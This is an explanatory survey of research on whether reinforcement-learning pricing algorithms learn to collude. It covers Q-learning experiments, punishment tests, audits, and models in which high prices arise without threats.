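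In this version of the proof, the programs never experiment, and because they share a table, they always make the same choice. Neither ever undercuts alone, so neither gets data on what that would earn. Bertrand and colleagues therefore extend the result to programs that occasionally choose at random, which was the harder part of the proof.

The theorem also assumes that win-stay-lose-shift can deter undercutting, which it can't do in Harrington's payoff table but could if undercutting earned 5 instead of 6. Another limitation is that rival firms would not normally share a table of estimates. But Calvano and colleagues found something similar with separate tables, where programs learned to collude almost perfectly if they started with very high estimates and made no random choices.

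The folk theorem does not predict whether firms will end up with high or low prices. In this proof, the starting estimates determine which, and whoever sets up the software chooses those estimates.

### Faster algorithms

Q-learning is slow because it updates only one entry in its table per period. It treats 1.54 and 1.58 as unrelated prices, so it has to learn about each one separately. It also can't learn to collude while its rival is choosing prices at random, because a random rival doesn't punish price cuts. The programs must experiment for long enough to fill their tables, then stop experimenting for long enough to learn how they respond to each other.

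Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tests a newer method called *soft actor-critic* in the same logit market. Each program consists mainly of two kinds of neural network. The critic estimates how profitable each price will be, and the actor chooses prices. The programs can choose any price within a range, and what they learn about one price also changes their estimates for similar prices. They learn how much to experiment in each situation instead of following a fixed schedule. They are designed to maximize average profit, so they need no discount factor.

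Frick ran 100 sessions of 50,000 periods each. Prices first fell towards the competitive level and then rose, as in the Q-learning experiment. But the profit gain averaged only about 30% and ranged from 10% to 60%.

Frick then forced each program in turn to cut its price for one period, and found that 36% of the cuts were unprofitable. The rival responded to these cuts by lowering its own price, and the two programs then raised their prices together in small steps. In one session that Frick examined in detail, the programs responded this way to small cuts, but a large cut moved both permanently to a price close to the competitive one. The response to large cuts resembles the grim trigger, which Calvano and colleagues never saw.

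The figure of 36% is hard to interpret by itself. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level, 41% of forced cuts were unprofitable. A cut near the competitive price gains little even if nobody punishes it, so a high share at that stage is weak evidence of collusion. The share fell to 29% after 30,000 periods, as prices rose, and then rose again. Frick attributes this later rise to programs that had learned to punish. The profitable cuts typically gained a few hundredths of a percent or less.

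With three firms, the average profit gain was about 25%, and 30% of outcomes passed the test. With four, punishments made a sizeable share of price cuts unprofitable only after about 100,000 periods. These programs therefore learn much faster than Q-learning, but their collusion is weaker and less reliable.

### How long would learning take in a real market?

At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. The actual time this would take depends on how often a firm sets its price.

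| Time between prices | 50,000 periods | 850,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 14 hours | 10 days |
| One minute | 35 days | 1.6 years |
| One hour | 5.7 years | 97 years |
| One day | 137 years | 2,300 years |

Firms can't shorten the process simply by changing prices more often. As Frick points out, a period must be long enough for customers to respond to the new price and for the firm to see the effect on its profit. A petrol station that changed its price every second would learn almost nothing from most of its prices. Calvano and colleagues suggest that financial markets, where trading is very fast, could fit millions of periods into days or even hours, though their model does not describe such markets.

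The simulated market also stays the same throughout training. A seller that changed its prices hourly would need almost a century of stable costs, demand and competitors to train its program this way, and for much of that time the program would choose many of its prices at random.

Den Boer and colleagues consider such timescales irrelevant to the firm because of the discount factor. At 0.95 per period, profit 200 periods ahead has a weight of about 0.00004. A firm that discounted the future this heavily would not give up any profit now to collude hundreds of thousands of periods later. Real firms are far more patient from one hour to the next, but Q-learning works badly when the discount factor is very close to 1.

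Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open problem but give reasons to think it is less severe than it looks. Their programs began to earn more than competitive profits long before they settled. Firms could also train their programs in a simulated market first, although programs trained with different partners initially lose most of their profit gain when paired with each other.

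Frick's programs shorten the learning time to about six years when prices change hourly, which is slow but shorter than the life of many firms. But faster learning does not always lead to punishment. Frick reports that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) sped up Q-learning by using economic theory to estimate what every other price would have earned, and that prices then usually settled at the competitive level. Frick also tried another modern method, *proximal policy optimisation*, which reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly prices, but its programs set high prices whatever their rivals did.

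## Is the price war after a price cut really a punishment?

When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, both prices recovered within a few periods, and the cut proved unprofitable. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish. Their critics mostly accept that prices behave this way but dispute the conclusion. A price war might follow a cut without being the reason prices are high, and a rival's response might make one kind of cut unprofitable while leaving others profitable.

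Lopes de Moraes and De Losso checked the result by training 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the market from the 2020 experiment. They then switched off learning and random choices and tested the fixed rules that remained. When they forced one program to cut its price, its rival lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs. Prices returned to their earlier level or cycle in 1,006 pairs, after 4.7 periods on average. This answers one objection by den Boer and colleagues, who had pointed out that the 2020 graphs showed averages, which might hide very different responses in individual sessions.

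The audit uses a *price index of collusion* (CI), which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The audited programs had an average CI of 0.67, which makes them about as collusive as the originals in the 2020 experiment, whose profit gain was 85%. The two measures differ because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and hardly at all near the monopoly price. If both firms charge 1.78, for example, the CI is 0.68 and the profit gain is 87%.

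### Price rises start price wars too

A punishment meant to deter undercutting should follow price cuts. Epivent and Lambin (2024) found in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* that aggressive price wars also follow price rises. In the audit, too, when one program raised its price to the monopoly level, the rival responded in 960 of 1,024 pairs by cutting its own price, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average.

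A firm has no need to punish a rise like this, because the rise already lowers the profit of the firm that makes it and benefits its rival. If both firms charge 1.78, each earns 0.323 per potential customer. If firm I then raises its price to 1.925, its profit falls to 0.262 and firm II's rises to 0.395. The response also doesn't look like an attempt to take advantage of firm I's high price, since the most profitable price against 1.925 is about 1.66, well above 1.51.

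The theory allows such a response. In Abreu's simple strategies, the same punishment follows any deviation, and a rule that starts a price war after every unexpected price can still be a best response. Epivent and Lambin accept that the behaviour is "admissible in equilibrium". They also found programs that had settled on outcomes worse than competition, which no cartel would want, and that penalised departures from them. The folk theorem permits this too.

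This evidence makes it unlikely that the programs learned a rule aimed specifically at undercutting, but it doesn't show that undercutting is profitable. A price war may still deter price cuts even if other events can also start it, because deterrence depends on what a cut earns.

### The same pattern without an equilibrium

Den Boer and colleagues built a pair of pricing rules for the two-price market that would pass the forced-deviation test even though one firm could easily earn more. Both firms price high except after a period in which firm I alone priced low. If firm I cuts its price once, both firms price low in the next period and then return to the high price. With the profits used in the paper, this makes the cut unprofitable for any discount factor above about 0.27.

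But firm I would keep its price high even if firm II undercut it forever, so the rules are not best responses to each other. The table compares these rules with two strategies that punish both firms.

| Last prices (firm I, firm II) | Den Boer and colleagues' pair | Win-stay-lose-shift | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | Both stay high | Both stay high | Both stay high |
| Low, high | Both low once, then high | Both low once, then high | Both low forever |
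| High, low | Both high | Both low once, then high | Both low forever |
| Low, low | Both high | Both high | Both low forever |

After a cut by firm I, the pair behaves exactly like win-stay-lose-shift. A researcher who also tested a cut by firm II would notice the difference, so this example requires a more thorough test, not a new kind of test. Den Boer and colleagues recommend also trying lasting price changes in both directions. A computer can check all 256 possible pairs of rules when there are two prices, but with 15 prices the number of pairs has 530 digits.

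Their simulations suggest that the problem is common. Of 1,000 pairs of Q-learning programs in the two-price market, 41% learned win-stay-lose-shift, 2.4% learned grim trigger and 3.6% learned to always price low. The other 53%, approximately, settled on rules that were not mutual best responses. Both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, so roughly 30 of those percentage points must have come from pairs that had not learned a collusive equilibrium.

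Den Boer and colleagues set a strict standard by requiring a best response in every situation, including those that arise only after a deviation. Calvano and colleagues had already reported that their programs very rarely met this standard. Some of the 53% may have had no profitable way to deviate from the prices they actually charged.

The same simulations also provide evidence for the original interpretation. Hardly any pairs adopted win-stay-lose-shift until the probability of a random choice fell to about 29%. Above that level, the strategy is not a best response, because a rival that often prices at random can't reliably reward a high price. The programs therefore rarely adopted this punishing rule before it was worth following. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also found that, in a simplified market, Q-learning programs punish deviations and the most successful ones learn win-stay-lose-shift.

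### Returning from anywhere

Calvano and colleagues found that prices returned to their usual levels from any situation in 92% of sessions, and interpreted this as a learned ability to restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found almost the same thing in 914 of 1,024 pairs (89%), but interpreted it as mechanical.

Once learning stops, the last two prices determine the next two. There are only 225 possible combinations, so prices must eventually repeat. If the two programs' rules allow only one repeating pattern, prices will return to it after any disturbance. To see how often this happens by chance, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers. Prices returned after 70.4% of forced deviations, compared with 99.2% for trained programs. The return took 14 periods on average for random pairs and five for trained pairs. Training therefore made the return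 faster and more reliable, but a return alone is weak evidence of punishment.

A return to high prices from every starting point isn't evidence against punishment either. In the two-price market, win-stay-lose-shift, which is a collusive equilibrium, returns to high prices from all four situations. So does den Boer and colleagues' pair, which isn't a collusive equilibrium. Abreu's stick-and-carrot strategy also returns from any situation, while grim trigger, which is undoubtedly a punishment, never returns after a price cut.

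Prices could end up in the same place after a price rise as after a price cut but take different routes there, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso go too far when they say that the shared end point explains why rises and cuts produce the same response. In den Boer and colleagues' pair, prices recover after a cut by either firm, but only a cut by firm I leads to a price war. The response to price rises therefore doesn't follow from where prices end up and is a separate finding.

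Calvano and colleagues had already argued against the mechanical explanation, using the size of the response. Suppose both programs charge 1.78 and one makes a small cut, to 1.74. In the next period both charge about 1.55, a much larger drop than the first cut. They call this overshooting, and argue that a stable system that simply drifts back after a disturbance would not behave this way. They add that the program that made the cut seems to anticipate the price war, because it lowers its price again even though its rival's last price was still high.

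This argument rules out a smooth return to the original price. It is weaker against the explanation in the audit, because a table treats 1.74 and 1.78 as unrelated entries, so a small change can lead to any price. But prices chosen at random from the 15 available would average 1.70, and trained programs consistently go much lower before they recover. They have evidently learned to price low in unfamiliar situations. That could be a punishment or a remnant of a stage of training when both programs were pricing competitively. Overshooting after a price rise fits either explanation.

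The effect of patience is harder to explain mechanically. Less patient programs in the 2020 experiment had much smaller profit gains, although they had the same memory and list of prices. This is expected if the prospect of lower profits later sustains high prices now, but it isn't conclusive, because a lower discount factor may also make learning less reliable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, argued that programs that experiment at random do learn genuine collusion. Lambin argues instead that the apparent punishments are spurious and that high prices result from the programs learning at the same time.

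### A cut that pays

The forced-deviation test changes one price and then lets the program go back to its own pricing rule, but a firm that wanted to profit from undercutting would also change its later prices.

In Harrington's two-price market, suppose firm II prices low only after a period in which firm I alone priced low. Firm I's rule is to price high whatever happens, and the discount factor is 0.9. If firm I is forced to cut its price once, it earns 6 in that period. It earns 1 in the next, when it returns to the high price and firm II prices low, and after that both firms earn 4 again. Firm I gains 2 and then loses 3, which is worth 2.7 today, so the single cut is unprofitable. But if firm I priced low in every period, its earnings would alternate between 6 and 2. That is worth about 41.1 today, compared with 40 for always pricing high. The test would wrongly indicate that firm II's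 response deters undercutting in general, when it deters only a single cut followed by a return to the high price.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked for this problem in their trained pairs. They first repeated the original test, and the one-period cut was unprofitable in 946 of 1,024 pairs (92%). On average, the cut gained 0.035 at once and lost 0.208 afterwards. They then calculated the most profitable way to deviate. With the rival's rule fixed, every price in every situation leads to a known profit and next situation, so a computer can find the best plan exactly using *dynamic programming*.

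The best deviation raised a program's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, with a median gain of 16.2% and a maximum of 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs had no profitable deviation, and only one pair consisted of two such programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because neither program tries the profitable deviations. They call the deterrence incomplete because it is genuine against a one-period cut but spurious against the best deviation.

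This argument bears more directly on the theory than the others against the punishment interpretation, because the theory requires that no deviation be profitable, but its practical importance is less clear. In the calculation, the deviating firm knows its rival's table perfectly, which a real competitor wouldn't. A firm could look for a profitable plan by experimenting, but failed attempts would reduce its profit, and a rival that was still learning might change its rule in the meantime. The 17.5% is therefore the most that a fully informed firm could gain, and a response that makes simple price cuts unprofitable might be enough to deter an ordinary firm.

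### Half of all sessions, or one pair in a thousand?

The audit seems to contradict the 2020 experiment. In that experiment, both programs played best responses on path in about half of all sessions, and the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. Both studies held the rival's rule fixed and calculated how much better a program could have done, but they may have made different assumptions about what the program would do later.

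The audit lets a deviating program choose the best price in every later period. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the 2020 calculation changed only one price and assumed that the program followed its learned rule from then on. The original description is ambiguous. It starts from a formula in which the program also makes the best choice in the next situation, which would make the calculation the same as the audit's. But it also refers to solving linear equations, and the equations are linear only if the program's later choices are already fixed.

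If the audit's reading is correct, the two results are compatible. In their 2020 paper, Calvano and colleagues report an average loss of just under 2% across all situations, including those off path. At a discount factor of 0.95, a firm that avoided a loss of this size in every period could gain up to about 20 times as much in total, so a gain of 17.5% is possible even if each single mistake is small. But Calvano and colleagues were then wrong to infer that any opponent, however clever, would have "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms".

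If both studies calculated full best responses, the difference must come from something else, such as training. Calvano and colleagues trained each pair until its rules settled, whereas the audit trained its main group for a fixed 2 million periods and restarted them from random prices every 10,000 periods. Two million periods is not unusually short, but a fixed limit can stop some pairs before they settle.

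Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule. The one-period cut was unprofitable in all five, but the best deviation still gained 10.4% on average, so following the original rule more closely reduced the gain without eliminating it. Five pairs are too few to show how often both programs play best responses, and several programs could have had nothing to gain despite the 10.4% average. Applying both calculations to the same thousand sessions, trained as in 2020, would probably settle the conflict.

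Training also complicates the audit's explanation of why profitable deviations survive. As random choices become rarer, the programs visit fewer situations, so many entries in their tables rest on little experience. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argued that a longer list of prices should make this worse and weaken coordination. With the same training time, they found that the CI fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200.

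But with 200 prices, each table has 8 million entries, and a program that trains for 2 million periods can't try most of them. The tables in the 2020 design start with the profits a program would earn against a rival that prices at random. According to den Boer and colleagues, the best price against such a rival is 1.583, which corresponds to a CI of 0.24. The programs with 100 or 200 prices may therefore have been charging roughly the price they started with. Calvano and colleagues, who let training continue until the programs settled, still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices.

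### Programs with new partners

Two programs that train together might learn a general rule for dealing with competitors, or they might only adapt to each other. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing programs from different sessions. They switched off random choices but let the programs keep learning. The profit gain immediately fell from 85% to about 20%, so what the programs had learned was almost entirely specific to their old partners. The profit gain then recovered to somewhat below its original level, and the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time the original training had taken.

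Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, switched off learning too. They used nearly the same market, with 20 prices and several levels of cost. During training, the profit gain averaged between 70% and 87%. When programs from different sessions met, they priced competitively on average, even when given more time. When the new rival also had different costs, the profit gain fell by 72% on average. High prices returned only if the programs could keep learning, and that again took a long time.

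The cause was *overfitting*, learning the peculiarities of the training examples instead of a pattern that holds more widely. Eschenbaum and colleagues compared two pairs of programs that had trained under identical conditions and settled on the same high price, but whose price wars looked quite different. One pair returned to the high price from every situation, while the other could end up at several outcomes. When the researchers matched a program from one pair with a program from the other, the two no longer reached the high price in the cases shown.

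The audit repeated the exercise with 2,000 new pairings and learning switched off, and the CI fell from 0.669 to 0.134. If both firms steadily charged the price corresponding to a CI of 0.134, their profit gain would be about 22%, close to the 20% that Calvano and colleagues saw before their programs adapted.

A fall like this doesn't by itself show that the original pairs weren't colluding. Suppose one program has learned to charge 1.78 and punish anything else, while another does the same at 1.85. When they meet, each treats the other's normal price as a deviation, and they may keep punishing each other indefinitely. Under Harrington's definition, collusion depends on how the firms' strategies fit together, so it is a property of the group. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found an equally large fall, to 0.138, among programs whose original pairs had settled on the same price, so disagreement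 about the price can't be the main reason. The programs lacked a common way to return to that price from other situations.

They also paired each program with a scripted rival that used grim trigger. Both started at the cooperative price, and the rival would have kept its price high forever as long as the program did too. Instead, 1,577 of the 2,048 programs (77%) undercut it within four periods and ended the cooperation for good. This is strong evidence that the programs had not learned a general rule such as "don't undercut a firm that punishes". It is weaker evidence about how they treated their old partners. A program that had settled on some other price was already off path when the test began, and because learning was switched off, it could not learn how the new rival would respond.

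Another of the audit's tests is less informative, because a textbook punishment would also do badly on it. The test compares each program's responses to its rival's last price with the prices that would maximise one-period profit, and the average correlation is only 0.18. But under grim trigger, a firm charges the same competitive price after every deviation, large or small, and firms in a stick-and-carrot price war deliberately give up short-run profit. More usefully, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishing rules by hand and confirmed that they fit into the same 225-situation table, so the programs had room for a clear rule of this kind but didn't learn one.

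### What this means for software in use

These experiments suggest that pricing programs are unlikely to collude when they first meet if firms trained them separately and no longer update them. A firm that trains its program in a simulated market can't be sure that the simulated competitor matches the real one, and even small differences in training can lead to incompatible rules. A new competitor or a replacement program could disrupt an existing pair in the same way.

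Programs that continue to learn can recover from the collapse. Calvano and colleagues' rematched programs did so over tens of thousands of periods. For firms that change prices hourly, 20,000 periods would mean about 2.3 years of lower earnings, compared with about two weeks for firms that change prices every minute and can learn from each change. The collapse also matters less if the same supplier trains both firms' programs together, because each program would then compete with the program it had learned with.

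When Eschenbaum and colleagues let each program see only its own last price, not its rival's, high prices emerged at some cost levels, mainly the higher ones. The programs charged almost the same prices when paired with new rivals, without any further learning. With less information to react to, they had learned simpler rules that worked with unfamiliar rivals. The researchers therefore worry less about programs coordinating by themselves than about firms coordinating on how to design them, for example through a shared industry view of which settings work best.

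These programs cannot retaliate against a price cut, because they never observe one. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) also found that programs can learn reward-punishment schemes that don't depend on the rival's actions at all. In this "self-punishment", as Courthoud calls it, a program's own rule, rather than its rival's response, makes departing from the high price costly.

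## Can algorithms keep prices high without any threat?

In several simulations, programs that keep no record of past prices settled on high prices, even though they had no rule for punishing a price cut. Some stopped looking for a better price too early, and others underestimated how many sales a lower price would win. Prices can also stay above the competitive level when neither firm is making a mistake.

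### Too little exploration

In Harrington's two-price market, suppose firm I's program has no memory and tries the low price only a few times, early on, while firm II is also pricing low. It records a profit of 2. Later both programs happen to price high and earn 4 each. Undercutting would now earn firm I 6, but its program still estimates the profit from the low price at 2 and never tries it again. If the same has happened with firm II's program, both prices stay high, although either firm could immediately raise its profit by half by undercutting.

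Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied programs that trade a storable good, such as electricity held in batteries. Battery owners buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. Every trade narrows the price gap, so the owners can earn more together by trading less. The programs' only instruction was to maximise profit, using past market prices and their own earnings. They quickly made decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than excessive sophistication. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, add that such programs store too little information to make threats, and that they reach high prices only when their ability to explore is limited.

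If poor exploration keeps prices high, the learning period is a good time to intervene, because a program that has stopped exploring won't find the better price by itself. Abada and Lambin found that a regulator may be able to restore good outcomes by intervening then or by enforcing decentralised learning.

### Updating only the price just charged

Exploration also works badly when a program learns about only one price at a time. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) simulates two firms that sell the same product at a unit cost of 2 to customers who will pay up to 10. The cheaper firm makes all the sales, which total 1 per period. The firms choose from 100 prices about 0.10 apart, and the competitive price is 2.03 or 2.13.

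The programs have no memory, give no weight to future profit and always charge the price with the highest estimated profit. Every estimate starts between 10 and 20, although no firm can earn more than 8. Any price a program charges therefore earns less than estimated, so the program lowers its estimate for that price and eventually tries another.

In the *asynchronous* version, a program updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. Each time that price earns nothing because the rival was cheaper, the estimate falls by 10%. An estimate that starts at 15 is down to about 3.1 after 15 such periods. Suppose that all their other estimates have fallen this low when both programs charge 8.39 in the same period. Each earns about 3.2, which is more than its estimate for any other price, so both charge 8.39 again. Charging one step less would earn about 6.3, but the program's estimate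 for that price dates from periods when the rival was cheaper, and the program never revises it. High prices are more likely to stick than low ones because the falling estimates drop below the profit from a shared high price before they drop below the profit from a shared low price.

In the *synchronous* version, a program also calculates what every other price would have earned against the price its rival charged. When both charge the same high price, each program raises its estimate of what the next lower price would earn, and one soon undercuts the other. These programs settled at the competitive level after about 115 periods, while the asynchronous ones took about 4,550 periods to settle.

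| Number of firms | Median price, asynchronous | Share of asynchronous runs above the competitive price | Median price, synchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.39 | 100% | 2.13 |
| 3 | 2.84 | 72% | 2.13 |
| 4 | 2.13 | 20% | 2.13 |
| 5 | 2.03 | 12% | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.03 | 0.1% | 2.03 |

Adding competitors largely eliminates high prices in this market, but not in every market. In a logit market, where products differ, about 61% of asynchronous runs with six firms still ended with prices above the competitive level.

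A synchronous program requires information on its rival's price and on how customers respond to prices. Asker and colleagues also tested a version that uses only the fact that customers buy less at higher prices. If this program sells nothing at a price of 6, it lowers its estimates for all higher prices at once, because it would have sold nothing at those prices either. This reduced prices far more than random experiments did. Asker and colleagues expect real pricing software to use at least this much information, because even a simple shopkeeper can infer something about other prices from the sales at one.

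Synchronous programs also settled above the competitive level when they remembered past prices and gave weight to future profit, though at much lower prices than asynchronous programs. Part of the increase seemed to come from punishment, since a price cut would have reduced later profits. But a comparison with programs that could not respond to past prices showed that much of the increase had nothing to do with punishment.

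### Does random exploration produce genuine collusion?

In 2021, Calvano and colleagues argued that random exploration leads to genuine collusion. They were replying to Asker and colleagues, whose programs had explored mechanically, by working through estimates that started too high.

The published version of the reply, *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), compares the two methods in a similar market with a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. All the programs were asynchronous. One group started with estimates that were too high. The other started with neutral estimates and sometimes chose prices at random, less often as time went on. At the settings used, a program makes about 2,500 random choices, or roughly 170 for each of the 15 prices.

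Without memory, programs with inflated starting estimates settled well above cost, while programs that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. The same difference appeared when the programs had memory but gave almost no weight to the future. Programs that explored at random earned more than 80% of monopoly profit only if they had memory and were patient, and forced-deviation tests showed that these programs punished price cuts. The tests found no such punishment when programs with inflated starting estimates charged high prices despite having no memory or patience.

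This reply is convincing about the 2020 experiment, where removing memory or patience also removed most of the profit gain, but less convincing about software in use. Asker and colleagues found that adding random experiments to their programs lowered prices only a little, but they had kept the high starting estimates, and the experiments lasted only twice as long as the original programs took to settle. Calvano and colleagues also found that prices moved closer to cost as random exploration became more important. Firms might not allow that much exploration, since random prices cost them money. At one price an hour, 2,500 random choices would take more than three months.

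Calvano and colleagues also point out that Asker and colleagues' synchronous programs are built on the assumption that rivals will behave competitively. That assumption makes collusion harder to learn, but genuine collusion still emerged where it was possible.

### Experiments that coincide

Sellers with many products often use software that ignores competitors and looks only at the seller's own prices and profits. Another paper called *Algorithmic collusion*, by Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), examines what happens when two competing sellers both use such software. If one seller charges *p* and the other charges *r*, the first sells 0.48 − 0.9*p* + 0.6*r*. Supply costs nothing, so the competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80.

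Suppose a seller estimates its sales using only its own price, and its price and its rival's have always moved together. When both prices rise by 0.10, the seller loses 0.09 in sales because of its own increase and gains 0.06 because of its rival's. It sees a loss of only 0.03, so its customers seem much less sensitive to price than they are. The most profitable price on this estimate is 0.48/(2 × 0.3) = 0.80, the monopoly price. If the two prices had varied independently, the seller would have seen the full loss of 0.09, and both sellers would eventually have charged 0.40.

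Prices can move together even if the programs have no contact. Hansen and colleagues used a method called *upper confidence bound*, which scores each price by adding its average profit so far to a bonus that is larger for prices the program has rarely tried. The program charges the price with the highest score.

In Harrington's table, each program would try both prices once in the first two periods. Suppose they start with different prices. One earns 6 from the low price and then 1 from the high price, while the other earns the same two profits in the opposite order. Both now have identical records, so they choose the same price in every later period, earning 4 each when it is high and 2 each when it is low. Hansen and colleagues proved that in a two-price market without random demand, the share of periods in which such programs charge the low price shrinks towards zero.

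Random changes in demand disrupt this pattern by giving the programs different results from the same price. In simulations with 91 prices, the median price was 0.47 when profits were noisiest and 0.75 when they were least noisy. The two prices ended up within 0.01 of each other in 3% of the noisiest runs and 69% of the least noisy ones. Competition returned when the programs instead chose a random price 1% of the time, independently of each other, and the median price was then about 0.41 at almost every noise level.

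Prices also depend on what the sellers have to estimate. The online appendix to *Algorithmic collusion* describes earlier work by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) on sellers who also ignore their rivals. If the sellers know how sensitive customers are to price and estimate only the overall level of demand, prices become competitive. If they instead know the level and estimate the sensitivity, they reach the monopoly price.

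Hansen and colleagues also looked at 830 products on Amazon, comparing the prices of each product's top two sellers. The correlations between the two sellers' prices clustered near 0 and 1, as in the simulations. Where demand seemed steadiest, judging by how regularly customers left reviews, the two sellers' prices were more closely correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices. This fits the theory, but they could not observe the sellers' software, costs or sales, and do not claim to have identified the cause.

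### Estimates that move together

Random experiments don't always prevent the problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) show that two programs' estimates can become linked even when each program experiments independently, an effect they call *spontaneous coupling*.

In one pricing example, two firms with no costs can each charge 0.5 or 2. The cheaper firm makes all the sales, which equal 3 minus its price, and the firms split sales equally if their prices match. Each firm earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. If only one firm charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. A firm therefore earns more at the low price, whatever its rival charges.

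Suppose both programs are charging 2 and earning 1 each. Each occasionally tries 0.5 and earns 1.25, so its estimate for the low price gradually rises. Once that estimate exceeds 1, the program switches to the low price. Its rival then sells nothing at 2 and soon switches too. Both now earn only 0.625, so their estimates for the low price fall quickly. They rarely try the high price during this phase, so their estimates for it stay close to 1. Before long, the high price again has the higher estimate.

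The table shows this with a learning rate of 0.1, for two programs that switch to the low price together and don't experiment in the next two periods.

| | Estimate for the low price | Estimate for the high price, if the program updates only the price charged | Estimate for the high price, if the program updates both |
|---|---|---|---|
| When both switch | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After one period | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
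| After two periods | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Programs that update their estimate only for the price they charged go back to the high price after two periods. Programs that update their estimates for both prices keep the low price, because their updates also reflect that they would have sold nothing at 2 while the rival charged 0.5.

These programs have no memory of past prices. When one firm cuts its price, the other follows, and both prices recover because one of the programs' estimates is out of date. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that an observer couldn't distinguish this outcome from collusion in a market where firms can't see each other's prices, as in Green and Porter's theory of price wars.

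Frequent exploration can also break the link. Banchio and Mantegazza study a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 3.6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a player who defects alone earns 3.8. According to their formula, programs might have to choose at random about two-thirds of the time to be sure of learning to defect, whereas researchers typically use 10% or less. The proof assumes that both programs start with the same estimates, but simulations without this assumption produced similar cycles.

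### A faster rival

The programs described so far all fail to find a more profitable price. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) show that prices can also rise when firms make no such mistake. In their model, firms may differ in how often they can change prices, and they choose pricing rules that respond to their rivals' prices. Brown and MacKay look for a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, in which a firm's choice can depend on current conditions, such as its rival's current price, but not on who undercut whom in the past. This excludes reward-punishment strategies.

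For example, suppose firm I changes its price once a week, while firm II's software checks that price every hour and charges whatever is most profitable in response. With Hansen and colleagues' demand function, firm II's best price is 0.267 + *r*/3 when firm I charges *r*, so firm II matches about a third of any change in firm I's price. A price cut therefore wins firm I fewer customers than it would if firm II's price stayed the same, and a price rise loses it fewer. Firm I takes this into account when it sets its price.

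| | Firm I's price | Firm I's profit | Firm II's price | Firm II's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | 0.400 | 0.144 | 0.400 | 0.144 |
| Firm II follows almost immediately | 0.457 | 0.146 | 0.419 | 0.158 |

Both firms charge more than the competitive price and earn more. The faster firm charges less than the slower one and gains more.

Unlike a firm in a stick-and-carrot price war, firm II gives up no profit by reacting, and would react the same way if the market were about to close. One might still call its reaction a threat, because it discourages firm I from cutting its price.

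Prices in the example would return to 0.40 if the two firms had to set them at the same time, without seeing each other's choices. The same logic applies to the petrol market where competition weakened after one retailer lost access to its rivals' prices.

In a 2019 version of the paper, Brown and MacKay studied hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs at five large online retailers and found evidence that the retailers had different pricing technology. Some could change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. The model requires these conditions, but they don't by themselves show how much the technology raised prices. The model also implies that sellers with different technology will charge different prices, and that simple pricing algorithms can make mergers raise prices more. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), a law review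 article that MacKay co-wrote, treats higher prices from pricing technology as a distinct harm to consumers that earlier work had missed by concentrating on collusion.

### A rival that never responds

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices can be high even when one firm ignores everything its rival does. The other firm uses a *no-regret* learning algorithm, which means its average regret per period shrinks towards zero however its rival behaves. *Regret* is how much more a firm would have earned by always charging the single price that turned out best, if its rival's prices had been the same.

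A *no-swap-regret* algorithm meets a stricter standard. The firm could not have earned appreciably more by taking any one of the prices it charged and replacing it with another every time it was used. Suppose prices come in steps of 0.1 and the cheaper firm makes the sale. The rival charges 1 and then 0.3, while the firm charges 0.9 and then 0.5. The firm earns 0.9 in total, and no single price charged both times would have earned more, so it has no regret. But replacing 0.5 with 0.2 would have earned another 0.2, so it has swap regret.

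Suppose two firms with no costs compete for one customer per period. The customer buys from the cheaper firm and will pay up to 1. If the available prices are close together, the competitive price is close to zero. Firm I uses a no-swap-regret algorithm. Firm II draws each price at random between 0 and 1 and never reacts to firm I.

If firm I charges *x*, it makes the sale with probability 1 − *x* and earns *x*(1 − *x*) on average. Its average earnings are highest at *x* = 0.5, so firm I learns to charge 0.5 and earns 0.25. Firm II makes the sale when it draws a price below 0.5, and earns 0.125 on average. The customer pays 0.375 on average instead of almost nothing.

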